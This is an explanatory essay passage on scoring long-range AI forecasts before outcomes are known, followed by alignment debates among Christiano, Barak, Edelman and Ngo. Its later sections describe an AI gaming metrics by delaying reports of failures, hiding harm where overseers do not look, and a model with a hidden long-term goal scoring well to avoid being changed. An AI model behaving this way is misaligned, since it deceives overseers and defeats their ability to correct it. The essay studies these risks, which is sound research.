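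The method relies on forecasters expecting each other to look for the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. One remedy is to include a forecaster who the others know always does the work.

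In the first study, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. One group could win a bonus for being close to the outcomes, and another for being close to superforecasters' forecasts. A control group could win the bonus only by lottery. On a standardised measure of error (lower is better), the median was −0.53 for the group scored against outcomes, −0.52 for the group scored against superforecasters and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the group scored against outcomes did slightly better than the group scored against superforecasters.

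That is a good result, but Lehmann points out that these people were predicting superforecasters, not each other, and the superforecasters were rewarded for matching the outcomes. The study therefore shows that a skilled forecaster's prediction can substitute for the outcome over a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence about two groups that are rewarded only for matching each other.

The second study did use two such groups, each with about a dozen experienced forecasters. In the summer of 2020, they estimated how 13 policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total deaths without any new policy, which could later be compared with official figures. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but the country had reported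 317,000 by the end of September. Paying each team based on the other team's median can't penalise an error that both teams make.

The same could happen to the agency. Suppose that the immune programme really has a 10% chance of success and that two panels each have a median of 2%. A panellist who knows better gets these Brier penalties:

| Panellist's report | Penalty against the other panel's median | Expected penalty against the outcome |
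|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.0964 |
| 10% | 0.0064 | 0.0900 |

Reciprocal scoring rewards a panellist for repeating an error that the other forecasters make, exactly as much as scoring against the outcome would have rewarded the correct answer. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs, although the differences were small on average. The method would probably work less well with two copies of an AI model than with two human teams, because the copies learned from the same text and could give the same easy answer without communicating.

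In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless recommend the method for long-range scenarios. They argue that even modest gains that only help with planning one to five years ahead could save many lives.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

The economist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. It asks everyone for their own answer and for a prediction of how the others will answer. An answer then scores well if more people give it than the group predicted:

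$$\text{score of an answer} = \log \frac{\text{share of people who gave it}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

Say the agency asks 100 physicians whether the immune programme will succeed. Thirty say yes, while the average prediction was that 20% would. A "yes" scores $\log(30/20) = 0.41$ and a "no" scores $\log(70/80) = -0.13$, although most physicians said no. The average is a geometric mean, and people get a further score for predicting the shares accurately.

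Honest answers can score well here because people treat their own opinion as a sample of what others think. A physician who has seen promising results expects other physicians to have seen them too, so she expects more "yes" answers than her sceptical colleagues do. She should therefore expect her honest answer to be the surprisingly common one. The argument assumes that everyone started with the same beliefs and that the others answer honestly. The original version also needs a large group.

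Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such mechanisms and concluded that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. Most experiments on the truth serum told participants that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the scoring. In one of these, people who had to give real money donated 44% of their earnings, while people asked hypothetically said they would donate 77%. A third group, also asked hypothetically but told that honesty would pay, said 47%. The announcement clearly brought hypothetical answers closer to real donations, but it might have worked just as well with no scoring rule behind it. In another experiment, participants saw only their scores and claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on. This is better evidence for the scoring itself, though it concerns honesty about one's own knowledge rather than forecasts.

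People can also learn to exploit such rules. In an experiment on peer prediction, a related method, participants played the same game many times, saw what each combination of answers would pay, and soon coordinated on false answers that paid more. Participants on a fixed wage told the truth more often. The game made cheating unusually easy, but AI training also repeats a task many times and reinforces whatever earns a high reward.

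Forecasters who all answer honestly can still make the same mistake. If all 100 physicians had read the same flawed study of mice, their sincere answers could be wrong and still score well.

### Markets that settle themselves

An ordinary prediction market pays traders according to the outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with the market's last prediction. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier predictions and add their own. After each prediction the market closes with a small, fixed probability. If the last trader says $r$, someone who moved the market from $q_0$ to $q$ receives

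$$r \log\frac{q}{q_0} + (1-r)\log\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}$$

A trader who reads an encouraging pilot study might raise the predicted chance that the immune programme succeeds from 10% to 25%. She gains 0.26 if the final prediction is 40% and loses 0.07 if it is 10%. The last few traders get a flat fee instead, because each of them could sway the final prediction too easily.

The last trader has seen everyone else's predictions, so the final number should contain more information than any earlier one. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest prediction is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody expects to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. If all traders repeat the same number, nobody improves the market and everyone scored this way gets zero, which is less than they could expect from predicting honestly.

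The proof assumes that traders start with the same beliefs and that each one's evidence is independent of the others' once we know whether the event happens. The second condition is hard to meet in a small field such as immune ageing. For example, four traders might all have read the same encouraging pilot study, each believing that the others have separate evidence. Suppose an encouraging result is three times as likely if the programme will succeed as if it will fail. The first trader correctly raises the probability from 10% to 25%. The second assumes that the first had other evidence and raises it to 50%. The third raises it to 75% and the fourth to 90%, so the same study has been counted four times. If the market closes at 90%, all four make a profit, although the evidence supports only 25%.

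A company that wants the grant could also manipulate the market by buying heavily to push the price up. In an ordinary market, other traders could profit by correcting the price, because the outcome would eventually prove them right. In this one, they profit only if the last trader agrees with the correction.

The limited evidence on markets of this kind is encouraging. In *Self-resolving information markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij compared markets that paid according to outcomes with otherwise identical ones that were settled without using the outcome, and found practically the same average accuracy. Traders seem to have bet on what they thought would happen, but they might stop doing so if they discovered a more profitable strategy. Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested their design and called tests the most important next step.

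### Consistency between forecasts

An AI's mistakes can sometimes be found by comparing its answers to related questions, even if nobody else makes a forecast. If it gives the immune programme a 60% chance of meeting its target and a 50% chance of missing it, at least one number is wrong whatever happens in 2046. Changing them to 55% and 45% would lower the total Brier penalty for the two forecasts by 0.005, from 0.41 to 0.405 if the programme succeeds and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it fails.

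Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure such errors by the profit that a trader could be sure of making. Someone with the AI's beliefs would pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar on success and 50 cents for one that returns a dollar on failure. The two tickets together return exactly one dollar, so the seller is certain to gain ten cents. The paper's own measure uses a market in which prices change as people trade. If the AI gives an event the probability $p$ and its opposite the probability $q$, the guaranteed profit is

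$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

This is about 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%, which add up to ten points more than 100%. It is about 0.057 for forecasts of 89% and 1%, which add up to ten points less. A forecast of 1% is a strong claim, so an error of the same size counts for more near 1%.

The paper uses ten checks, some of which test how a forecaster would respond to evidence. In the earlier example, an encouraging pilot study has a 24% chance and would raise the immune programme's chance of success to 25%, while a disappointing one would lower it to 5.3%. The forecast before the pilot therefore has to be

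$$0.24 \times 25\% + 0.76 \times 5.3\% \approx 10\%$$

An AI that forecast 20% before the pilot but agreed with the other three figures would fail this check today, twenty years before the programme's results are known.

Paleka and colleagues ran the checks on eight language models, with and without prompting them to reason step by step, and compared the results with the models' accuracy on questions that had resolved by September 2024. More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including one on conditional probabilities, though others were not very informative. The researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, so that developers can test forecasters before the answers are known.

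A correlation between consistency and accuracy across models doesn't mean that making one model more consistent will make it more accurate, because more capable models may be better at both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's answers to remove contradictions, the answers became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment but not on other checks, and they didn't become more accurate.

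Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success. For each question, they generated related ones, such as the opposite event or a narrower version of the same event. GPT-5.1, which could search the news, gave a probability and its reasoning for each question. A smaller language model then read these and revised the probabilities. The table gives the changes on 1,587 test questions from ForecastBench (negative is better). The last column measures cases in which the model gave a narrower event a higher probability than a broader one that includes it.

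| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Nearest set of consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model asked to reconcile them, without training | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained model removed every violation but made the forecasts less accurate. When the trained model could not see GPT-5.1's reasoning, its improvement in Brier score fell to 2.7%, so most of the gain came from that reasoning. Yuan and colleagues trained their model on the outcomes of earlier questions as well as on consistency. The agency could train on outcomes for short-run questions but not for questions about 2046.

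The agency can't use consistency to determine which of two coherent opinions is correct. The two panel members in the earlier example started at 10% and 2% and updated correctly on the pilot, so both would pass a consistency check.

### Scoring each forecast against the next one

Forecasts of the same event at different times have to fit together too. An AI that expects to say 30% next month whatever it reads should say 30% now. More generally, today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts the AI might make next month, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is:

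$$p_t = E[p_{t+1}]$$

Srinivasan and colleagues prove a version of this for two people. If an honest forecaster shares her probability with someone who believes her and has more evidence, she expects that person's probability to equal her own on average. Developers could use this rule to train on chains of forecasts, penalizing each link by $(p_t - p_{t+1})^2$. A twenty-year question with monthly links would then provide 240 scores, the first after one month.

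Chains can expose predictable drift. If an AI's forecasts for new drugs start at 30% and fall by half a point nearly every month, developers can see within a year that it starts too high by its own later standards. They can also check whether it changes its mind too much. For an honest forecaster that uses evidence correctly, the expected size of a change is tied to how much uncertainty it removes:

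$$E\left[(p_{t+1} - p_t)^2\right] = p_t(1-p_t) - E\left[p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})\right]$$

For the pilot study, both sides are about 0.0071. An AI whose forecast jumps between 5% and 15% every month adds 0.12 to the left side each year. Within two years, its forecast will have moved more than real evidence could justify on average over all twenty years.

However, an AI can pass nearly all these tests by never changing its forecast. If it forecasts 60% every month, its penalty is zero on the first 239 tests. Only the last test compares its forecast with the outcome, and the penalty there is 0.16 if the event happens or 0.36 if it doesn't. If 60% was the right probability at the start, the expected total is 0.24. An honest AI that starts at 60% and learns from the news has the same expected total, but it incurs part of that penalty each time it revises its forecast.

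So the two do equally well over twenty years, but not over the five years for which the agency's developers can train. On the first 60 links, the AI that ignores all news gets a perfect score, and the AI that learns from news scores worse. Training on these links alone would therefore teach the AI to ignore news. If the right probability had been 30%, the expected penalty for ignoring news would be 0.09 higher, but that too would come only in 2046.

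Developers could stop an AI from keeping its score at zero by repeating itself if they had a panel that has read the latest trials supply next month's number. The AI would then be predicting the panel's forecast, including any error that lasts from one panel to the next. Srinivasan and colleagues discuss a market with a similar rolling standard, which pays traders according to predictions made a fixed number of steps later. Traders are paid sooner than if they had to wait for the outcome, but the organiser's costs have no upper limit because the standard keeps changing.

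Chains are more promising for questions that resolve within a year. Developers could collect thousands of twelve-month chains, each ending in an outcome, and use them to train an AI to judge how much different kinds of evidence should move a forecast. They could also train a second copy without the final links. The difference in accuracy would show how much an AI can learn from the early links alone, though it would still be uncertain whether the skill would transfer to forecasts about 2046.

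### Surrogate outcomes

Medicine has long dealt with slow outcomes by measuring something earlier in their place, called a surrogate outcome. For example, a trial of a blood-pressure drug can measure blood pressure within weeks, whereas heart attacks may take years to occur. Unlike the other methods, this one uses new evidence about the world to score the forecast.

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang combined several such measurements into a surrogate index. They start with older data that contain both the early measurements $S$ and the final outcome $Y$, along with background facts $X$ such as age. From these they estimate the average final outcome for people with given early results:

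$$\mu(s, x) = E[Y \mid S = s, X = x]$$

They then run a new experiment, wait only for the early measurements, and compare the predicted outcomes of the two groups:

$$\text{long-run effect} = E[\mu(S,X) \mid \text{treated}] - E[\mu(S,X) \mid \text{untreated}]$$

For the immune programme, the early measurement might be how strongly older people respond to a vaccine. Suppose old records show that strong responders went on to have nine healthy years on average, and weak responders seven. In a new trial, the treatment raises the share of strong responders from 40% to 70%. The index then predicts an average of 8.4 healthy years with the treatment and 7.8 without it, so researchers can estimate a gain of 0.6 years without waiting twenty years.

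*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this calculation. First, nothing unmeasured may influence both who gets the treatment and how they fare, which random assignment ensures. Second, once the early measurements and background facts are known, knowing who got the treatment must not improve the prediction of the final outcome. This surrogacy assumption fails if the treatment has a side effect that changes the outcome but doesn't show up in vaccine response. Third, people with the same early results must have the same average outcome in the old data and in the new experiment.

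Athey and her co-authors tested the index on a job-training experiment in California. From employment in the first six quarters, they could estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error about 35% smaller than that of an estimate from the full nine years of data. The agency needs this kind of evidence, but its horizon is more than twice as long, and the experiment used early employment to predict later employment, not a different kind of outcome.

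Businesses have tested the method more often, over shorter periods. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from the index after one month were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target by revenue over one to six months did no detectably better than existing practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined experiments at Netflix. It found that the index identified enough of the worthwhile changes that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the benefit of faster testing outweighed the greater reliability of waiting. But a company that runs hundreds of experiments can tolerate some wrong decisions, whereas the agency is making a single large one. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that short-run effects in industry are often measured after seven days, and that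 the simplest surrogates multiply them by a conversion factor.

Surrogates have sometimes misled doctors badly. People with many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had been shown to suppress. Of the 755 patients who took the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo. An AI scored on how well its recommended drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats would have been rewarded for recommending these two, even though they increased deaths.

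*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes another way surrogates can fail. An unmeasured cause can affect both the early measurement and the final outcome, making the index overestimate the treatment's effect. For example, fit people may respond better to vaccines and also live longer for other reasons. If a stronger response itself adds only half a healthy year, the treatment's benefit is 0.15 years instead of 0.6. If the treatment also causes cancers that take away an average of 0.3 healthy years per patient, patients lose 0.15 years overall while the index shows a large gain. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox.

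Training an AI on the index would make these errors more likely to matter. The AI would search for programmes with high predicted benefits, including some that raise vaccine response without improving health. Even if the old records were an accurate guide to ordinary treatments, they could be a poor guide to the ones this search selects.

A longer horizon also requires older data. To estimate twenty-year effects directly, the agency needs vaccine-response measurements taken before 2006. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) avoids some of the wait by using surrogate results from one interval to predict those of the next. This extends the range of the estimate, but its accuracy depends on every prediction in the sequence.

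### Where people still have to judge

If forecasts are scored by how closely they agree with other people's forecasts, someone has to choose those people. An AI rewarded for matching the experts in the existential-risk tournament would score poorly if it were compared with the superforecasters instead, and the two groups' short-run records hardly help to decide which group to believe.

When forecasts conflict, someone has to decide which one to change. The AI that gives the immune programme a 20% chance of success before the pilot could make its forecasts consistent by lowering that figure to 10%, raising the chance of success after an encouraging pilot from 25% to 67%, or raising the chance of an encouraging pilot from 24% to 75%. The laws of probability allow all three changes, but each would lead the agency to quite different decisions. A model like the one Yuan and colleagues trained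 could choose between them, but nobody could check its choices on twenty-year questions against outcomes.

A chain also needs a final number. If the agency ends the chain after five years by asking its panel for that number, the answer will reflect five more years of trials but will still be an opinion about 2046.

A surrogate leaves physicians with a narrower question than the immune programme's whole chance of success. They have to judge whether the treatment could do harm that vaccine response wouldn't reveal, and whether that harm could outweigh the predicted gain of 0.6 healthy years. They can look for evidence of such harm in animal studies and in the side effects of similar drugs. For the blood-pressure programme, they can also compare the predictions with decades of completed trials, so the agency has much more reason to trust a surrogate in that programme than in the immune one.

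## Can people avoid long-run predictions by judging only the near future?

Scoring a forecast about 2046 early always requires someone to judge part of what will happen by then. The agency could instead ask its AI which plan will leave the agency safe, well informed and well funded a year from now. Whoever runs the agency then would be left to choose between the two programmes. They could postpone the choice for another year in the same way, and so on until somebody knew enough to choose.

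Waiting can be worth a lot. Suppose the agency can run the pilot study before it commits to either programme. In the earlier example, an encouraging pilot has a 24% chance and raises the immune programme's expected benefit to 25,000 healthy years. After a disappointing one, the agency would do better to fund the blood-pressure programme, with its 8,000. On average it can expect

$$0.24 \times 25{,}000 + 0.76 \times 8{,}000 = 12{,}080$$

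healthy years, compared with 10,000 if it funds the immune programme today, less whatever the pilot and the delay cost. Today's panel doesn't even need these figures. It only has to see that next year's panel will have the pilot results and will still have the money. But some choices don't stay open. If the immune researchers will take other jobs unless the grant arrives this year, waiting also affects 2046, and someone has to judge how much.

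### Each person chooses the next

Christiano and colleagues describe a version of this proposal for very capable AI in their work on eliciting latent knowledge. They assume this problem is solved, so an AI honestly answers any question about its predictions that people can understand. Even then, people couldn't simply ask how good the distant future will be, because they may lack the concepts to understand the answer. For example, nobody today knows how to tell whether an alien form of life would matter morally.

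People can compare two versions of tomorrow, though. Say the AI could lock someone's door tonight or leave it unlocked. It predicts that in one case the person will have eaten by tomorrow evening and in the other will have missed a meal. The person would rather leave later decisions to the one who has eaten. If $H_t$ is the person deciding at step $t$, then

$$H_{t+1} = \text{the person } H_t \text{ would most like to decide next}$$

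out of everyone in all the futures the AI is considering. The next person chooses in the same way, and so on for many steps. The AI then takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain will like best. Nobody has to wait for these people to exist, because the AI predicts the whole chain before it acts. By default people would choose their own near-future selves, but someone who is about to die could choose another person, and anyone could choose a machine.

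At the agency, this year's panel would choose among possible versions of next year's panel. It could ask the AI whether each version's members will have read the new trials, whether a drug company will be paying them, and whether they will be free to disagree. Each later panel would choose the next in the same way, looking no more than a year ahead, until the panel of 2046, which can see what the treatment did.

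For the most part, the AI only has to keep people safe, gain resources and influence for them, and let them decide later how to use these. Christiano and colleagues don't expect it to know in any detail what people will think in 2046. It can tell that future people will be unhappy if they have lost control, without knowing what they would have done with it.

### What each link requires

The chain works only if it is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI gathers resources, and if people accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to work out what is good. People must reason sensibly, and the AI must predict them well enough. The AI must also answer conditional questions, such as what someone would say next week if the AI took one action now and another later. Christiano and colleagues aren't sure this is a reasonable demand. They think it plausible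 only because any system that plans far ahead must consider such questions at least implicitly.

A small error at one link can spread to all the later ones. Suppose that each year a sound panel has a 2% chance of choosing a successor with badly distorted judgment. If a distorted panel always chooses another distorted one, the chance that the panel is still sound falls to about 67% after twenty years ($0.98^{20}$) and 13% after a hundred. If distorted panels instead have a 20% chance each year of being followed by a sound one, the chance that the panel is sound settles at about 91%. So over a long chain, the rate at which later people notice and correct errors matters more than the occasional error itself.

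Christiano and colleagues regard the risk as reasonable and essentially inevitable, because everyone already makes choices that affect what kind of person they will become, and hopes the result will be good. This argument is fair for ordinary mistakes but weaker for manipulation. A drug company has to win over only one panel, because that panel will tend to choose successors who share its opinions, and the rate of correction then falls towards zero.

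An honest AI might not warn people that they are being manipulated. Answers to the kind of question Christiano and colleagues hope to ask can reveal that the people on camera are really dead, but can't distinguish random influences on someone's opinions from a careful plan that works for reasons nobody understands. Their proposal to average over the people someone might have become could limit the damage, but if the manipulator is an outsider, the AI also has to consider what that manipulator could have done differently. The AI may be unable to predict any particular plan and have to reason about such plans in general terms. Christiano and colleagues call this approach plausible but far from certain to work.

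Later people also need a way to correct the AI's earlier actions. Someone far along the chain may find that the AI gathered too few resources years before, and that judgment should count against what the AI is about to do today. In later discussion, Christiano acknowledged that people may withhold such a judgment because it would count against the future in which they exist. For example, the predicted director of a large immune-ageing institute in 2046 has an obvious reason not to say that the agency should have funded the blood-pressure drug. Christiano said it wasn't clear how to handle this.

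### The company that runs on A/B tests

Christiano's 2020 essay on inaccessible information contains a more basic objection. People need to know which plan will put them in a position next year that is actually good, not just one that looks good, and much of what makes a position good is hard to observe. He imagines a company that makes every decision by A/B test, giving two versions of something to different customers and keeping the one that scores better on a chosen measurement. The company would use up every resource it didn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, it would lose its customers' goodwill, its research would stop, and it would be unable to hire and in trouble with regulators. All of this could happen even if every test result was accurate.

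Even money is harder to check than it looks. A company can check what its next bank statement will show, but it really needs to know who controls the account and what would happen if it tried to spend the money. A plan can improve the statement by leaking secrets or alienating an important ally, and competitors may deliberately hide this damage.

If the agency rewards an AI for next year's budget and number of published trials, the AI could raise both by rushing the studies. The laboratory records would get worse and the best immunologists would start looking for other jobs. A shorter horizon does make the problem easier, because someone could discover this next year by reading the notebooks and talking to the staff, whereas nobody can yet observe what happens in 2046. But the agency can't inspect everything, and training would favour plans that do their harm where it doesn't look.

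Judging next year's position also requires expectations about later years. The immunologists, for example, are valuable in 2027 mainly because of what they may discover by 2046. The agency can rely less on such expectations by preferring things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as cash and a good reputation, but it can't avoid them completely. Whether it should keep a freezer full of blood samples or sell the laboratory space depends on what researchers will want to study in 2040.

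### Keeping up with competitors

People who put off their decisions could also find that others have made the decisions for them. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) sets out a condition under which this wouldn't happen. The condition is that for any strategy an AI with conflicting goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has a corresponding strategy. That strategy would give them about as much flexible influence, which they could use for whatever they later decide they want. If the condition holds, people with helpful AI systems who start with half of the world's computers, land and minerals should end up with about half of the long-run influence.

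Wei Dai doubted that an AI could both defer to what people want now and compete over the long term. He argued that people make mistakes an ideal strategist would avoid, and that an AI deferring to their wishes would defer to those mistakes too. People may also fail to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that he meant short-term wishes like making money and staying in control of it, rather than starting a car company. Dai pointed out that Christiano had earlier described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that the proposal looked safe because of the narrow wishes and competitive because of the broad ones.

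Christiano answered that systems with such narrow aims were only a step in training, and that the AI people eventually used would value resources based on everything its competitors knew about which ones would be useful. To clear up the confusion, another reader listed six ways a preference can be short or long. Christiano replied that the preferences he had in mind were short in that they concern the near future and the next action rather than an open-ended goal. But he meant what people would want on reflection, which may differ from what they say when asked.

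The agency would therefore still need deliberated judgment, even with a shorter horizon. The AI would have to act on what the panel would want for next year after thinking it through, using knowledge about valuable resources that the panel may not have.

Strategy-stealing can fail for other reasons. People have to stay alive and interact with the world without being manipulated, while an AI that doesn't care about them could start a pandemic or cause a food shortage. It is also easier to build AI systems and institutions around goals when people can easily check whether those goals are being met. Christiano himself worried that people might hand their resources to an AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

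His 2020 essay describes an asymmetry that makes all this worse. To use AI to bring about human flourishing, people need one particular quantity to be accessible, namely how well things are really going for them. For danger, it is enough that any long-term goal that benefits from gaining influence is accessible. Suppose there are 50 such goals and each has an independent 5% chance of being accessible. The chance for one particular goal is 5%, but the chance that at least one is accessible is

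$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

The numbers are made up, and real goals wouldn't be independent, but the direction of the result is right. Christiano gives total reward over the next 50 years as a possible example, since a model trained on total reward over the next 50 minutes might extend it that far. A capable model may not extend its training so neatly, but it will still act in some way when people run it far outside its training conditions, and it may plan for some quantity that happens to be natural in its own representation of the world.

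The asymmetry leads to disaster only if somebody builds an AI that pursues such a goal and long-term planning gives that AI a large advantage over people who don't plan that far ahead.

### Does long-term planning pay?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that a company run entirely by AI would do much better than one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, they accept that AI will outperform people in many technical fields, and accept for the sake of argument that an AI could plan over years.

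Their main reason is that the world becomes unpredictable at long range, so extra intelligence eventually stops improving predictions. For example, a quantity might vary around a fixed average, with 80% of any departure from the average surviving to the next year. Someone who knows today's value exactly and understands the process perfectly can explain $0.8^{2h}$ of the variation $h$ years ahead. That is 64% after one year, 11% after five and about 0.01% after twenty, when their forecast is almost no better than always predicting the average.

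Barak and Edelman also cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1%. A reader objected that companies also choose leaders for other qualities, such as charisma, which would lower the average score even if intelligence helped at every level. The scores also cover only the human range, so they are weak evidence about a much more capable AI.

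Barak and Edelman's argument about training is stronger. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, an AI reaches a reward 10 steps away in about 60% of attempts, but a reward 100 steps away in only 0.6%. They therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short objectives. They don't expect such systems to sacrifice a reward now for a larger one later, because training, as in MONA, never adds the two together. One of their examples is GPT-3, a language model trained to predict one word or word fragment at a time. If it wrote "blah" about ten times, it would score badly at first, but each further "blah" would be easy to predict, so its total score could end up high. It doesn't do this, because training scored each prediction separately on text that people wrote.

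They conclude that people should use AI as an adviser that explains how each decision would improve something they can measure, such as market share. They wouldn't trust an AI executive with a plan that nobody could evaluate until it was finished. People can often check an answer they couldn't have found, just as undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics although it took physicists centuries to discover. The agency could follow this advice by having its AI design trials, search the literature and simulate the effects of decisions, while the panel chose what to fund. The agency would lose little by leaving that choice to the panel if nobody can foresee much about 2046.

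The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that errors wash out this way only in systems that stay within bounds. Resources and technology can keep growing, which lets an advantage accumulate. Suppose one funder's strategy increases its resources by one percentage point a year more than another's, while luck typically moves the gap between them by five points a year. The advantage grows in proportion to time $T$, but the typical effect of luck only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. The funder with the better strategy has a 58% chance of being ahead after one year, 67% after five and 81% after twenty.

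The reply to Kosoy was that such a process has a predictable part, which a fairly simple rule captures best, and an unpredictable part that is noise in the long run. This narrows the dispute to whether simple rules capture everything that can be predicted. In Tetlock's study, specialists on nuclear weapons still forecast better than other educated people 25 years ahead, so simple rules didn't capture everything predictable in that field. Another reader thought that a highly capable AI without an advantage in long-term planning would rely on short plans, such as breaking into computer networks. Barak and Edelman propose preventing this by using short-term AI to help people secure their systems.

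Barak and Edelman's essay is partly out of date. They wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, but developers now use it to train language models for tasks with many steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such systems, finds that as tasks get longer, developers are moving from rewards for final outcomes to rewards for individual steps. This supports Barak and Edelman's view that distant rewards are hard to learn from, but the difficulty hasn't stopped developers from building AI for longer tasks. The survey doesn't settle whether scaling up systems makes them any more reliable over long tasks.

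*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested AI agents on long AI research tasks and found that they were all good at carrying out a chosen approach, but differed more in how well they chose a direction and used feedback. This slightly resembles Barak and Edelman's strong engineers and weaker executives. But some models are already much better than others at choosing a direction, and the paper suggests training specifically for this. The tasks also took many steps rather than many years, so researchers could wait for the results and score them. The results help show how well AI systems carry out extended work, but they provide hardly any evidence about whether one could plan to 2046.

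### How short-term training could lead to long-term goals

Christiano agreed with much of Barak and Edelman's essay. He thought AI would probably have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined decisions, and that deliberately building narrow systems could significantly delay the most serious dangers, though not indefinitely. But he thought they had overlooked ways in which training for short-term results could produce systems with long-term goals.

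In one of these, developers lengthen the horizon themselves. Christiano's example is an AI that writes code for a business. The owner could reward the AI based on people's judgments of the code or on the results of running it. Relying on people's judgments may put the AI at a disadvantage, which creates pressure to use results. But an AI trained on results can learn to tamper with whatever the owner measures, and the natural response is to measure results over a longer period.

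The agency could go through the same steps. It rewards its AI for a laboratory's monthly results, and the AI learns to make the monthly figures look good by delaying reports of failed experiments. The failures come out within a year, so the agency starts to reward yearly results. That stops the delays, but it also rewards the AI for planning a year ahead, and the AI can still earn rewards through any trick that takes people two years to discover. Each correction is sensible, but after several, the agency has an AI that plans over long periods and whose remaining tricks are the ones people take longest to find. Christiano imagined this happening across the whole economy at once.

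His other mechanism could work without anyone changing the horizon. Suppose a model happens to acquire a long-term goal during training. It would have a reason to score well, because training would change the goal if it scored badly. Many different long-term goals would lead to this behaviour, while few short-term goals would produce equally good scores. It would be hard to tell from a model's behaviour which kind of goal it had. A commenter in the discussion called this plausible but speculative, and doubted that anyone could yet predict which kind of goal training would favour. Christiano also considered that a messy empirical question.

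Christiano had earlier debated similar questions with Richard Ngo. In *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, Ngo argued that very powerful narrow AI should improve people's ability to steer the future. Christiano accepted that people might benefit enormously. But human reasoning is almost the only thing that steers the future today, and he expected it to lose influence to other kinds of reasoning even while people benefited.

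Much of their disagreement was about what an AI learns from being rewarded for following instructions. It could learn either to follow them or to do whatever the person giving them will rate highly. Ngo thought the first was more natural, because early in training a model knows little about its overseers and may not have the concept of a reward. He also expected people to examine a finished system much more closely than any training example, perhaps with thousands of researchers studying its effects for years. If an AI did well under that scrutiny without having trained on it, few motives other than a real tendency to follow instructions could explain the result.

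Christiano replied that models were already responding to quirks in how people label and evaluate their answers. He was also less reassured by long evaluations, because an AI that had learned the wrong lesson could still behave in ways that looked good over long periods. In that case, people couldn't use the evaluations to find out which training methods taught the right lesson. He still thought there was a substantial chance of success if people really tried. At different times he argued that the chance was at least 25% or 50%, and that it was at most 50% or 75%. He compared the task to breeding animals to be helpful, which he considered plausible but challenging. He was more hopeful about a series of short steps, in which each model stays helpful just long enough to assist in training a slightly more capable one. As with the chain of panels, this depends on whether errors get corrected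 or passed on.

They also disagreed about how much long-horizon training would matter. Ngo expected there to be too little of it to reshape a model's motives. Christiano gave the example of a model that predicts one day ahead. He expected it to fail at first when asked to predict 10 or 100 days ahead, but thought a moderate amount of further training could improve it greatly.

*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) gives some support to Christiano's expectation about abilities. In a controlled environment, models taught only short, separate skills struggled to combine them into long plans, but adding a small amount of long-horizon data to the early training helped. So a system trained only on short tasks may stay limited to them, as Barak and Edelman hope, but developers may not need much extra data to remove the limit.

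That experiment measured models' abilities, but Ngo and Christiano were mainly arguing about what goals models would have. Researchers could study goals in a simulated world whose true state they know. They would first train a model to follow instructions over short periods, rewarding it based on a flawed measurement that it could learn to exploit, and then train it a little over longer periods. Finally, they would test it over still longer periods, where following the instructions and scoring well on the flawed measurement would require different actions, and see which it did.
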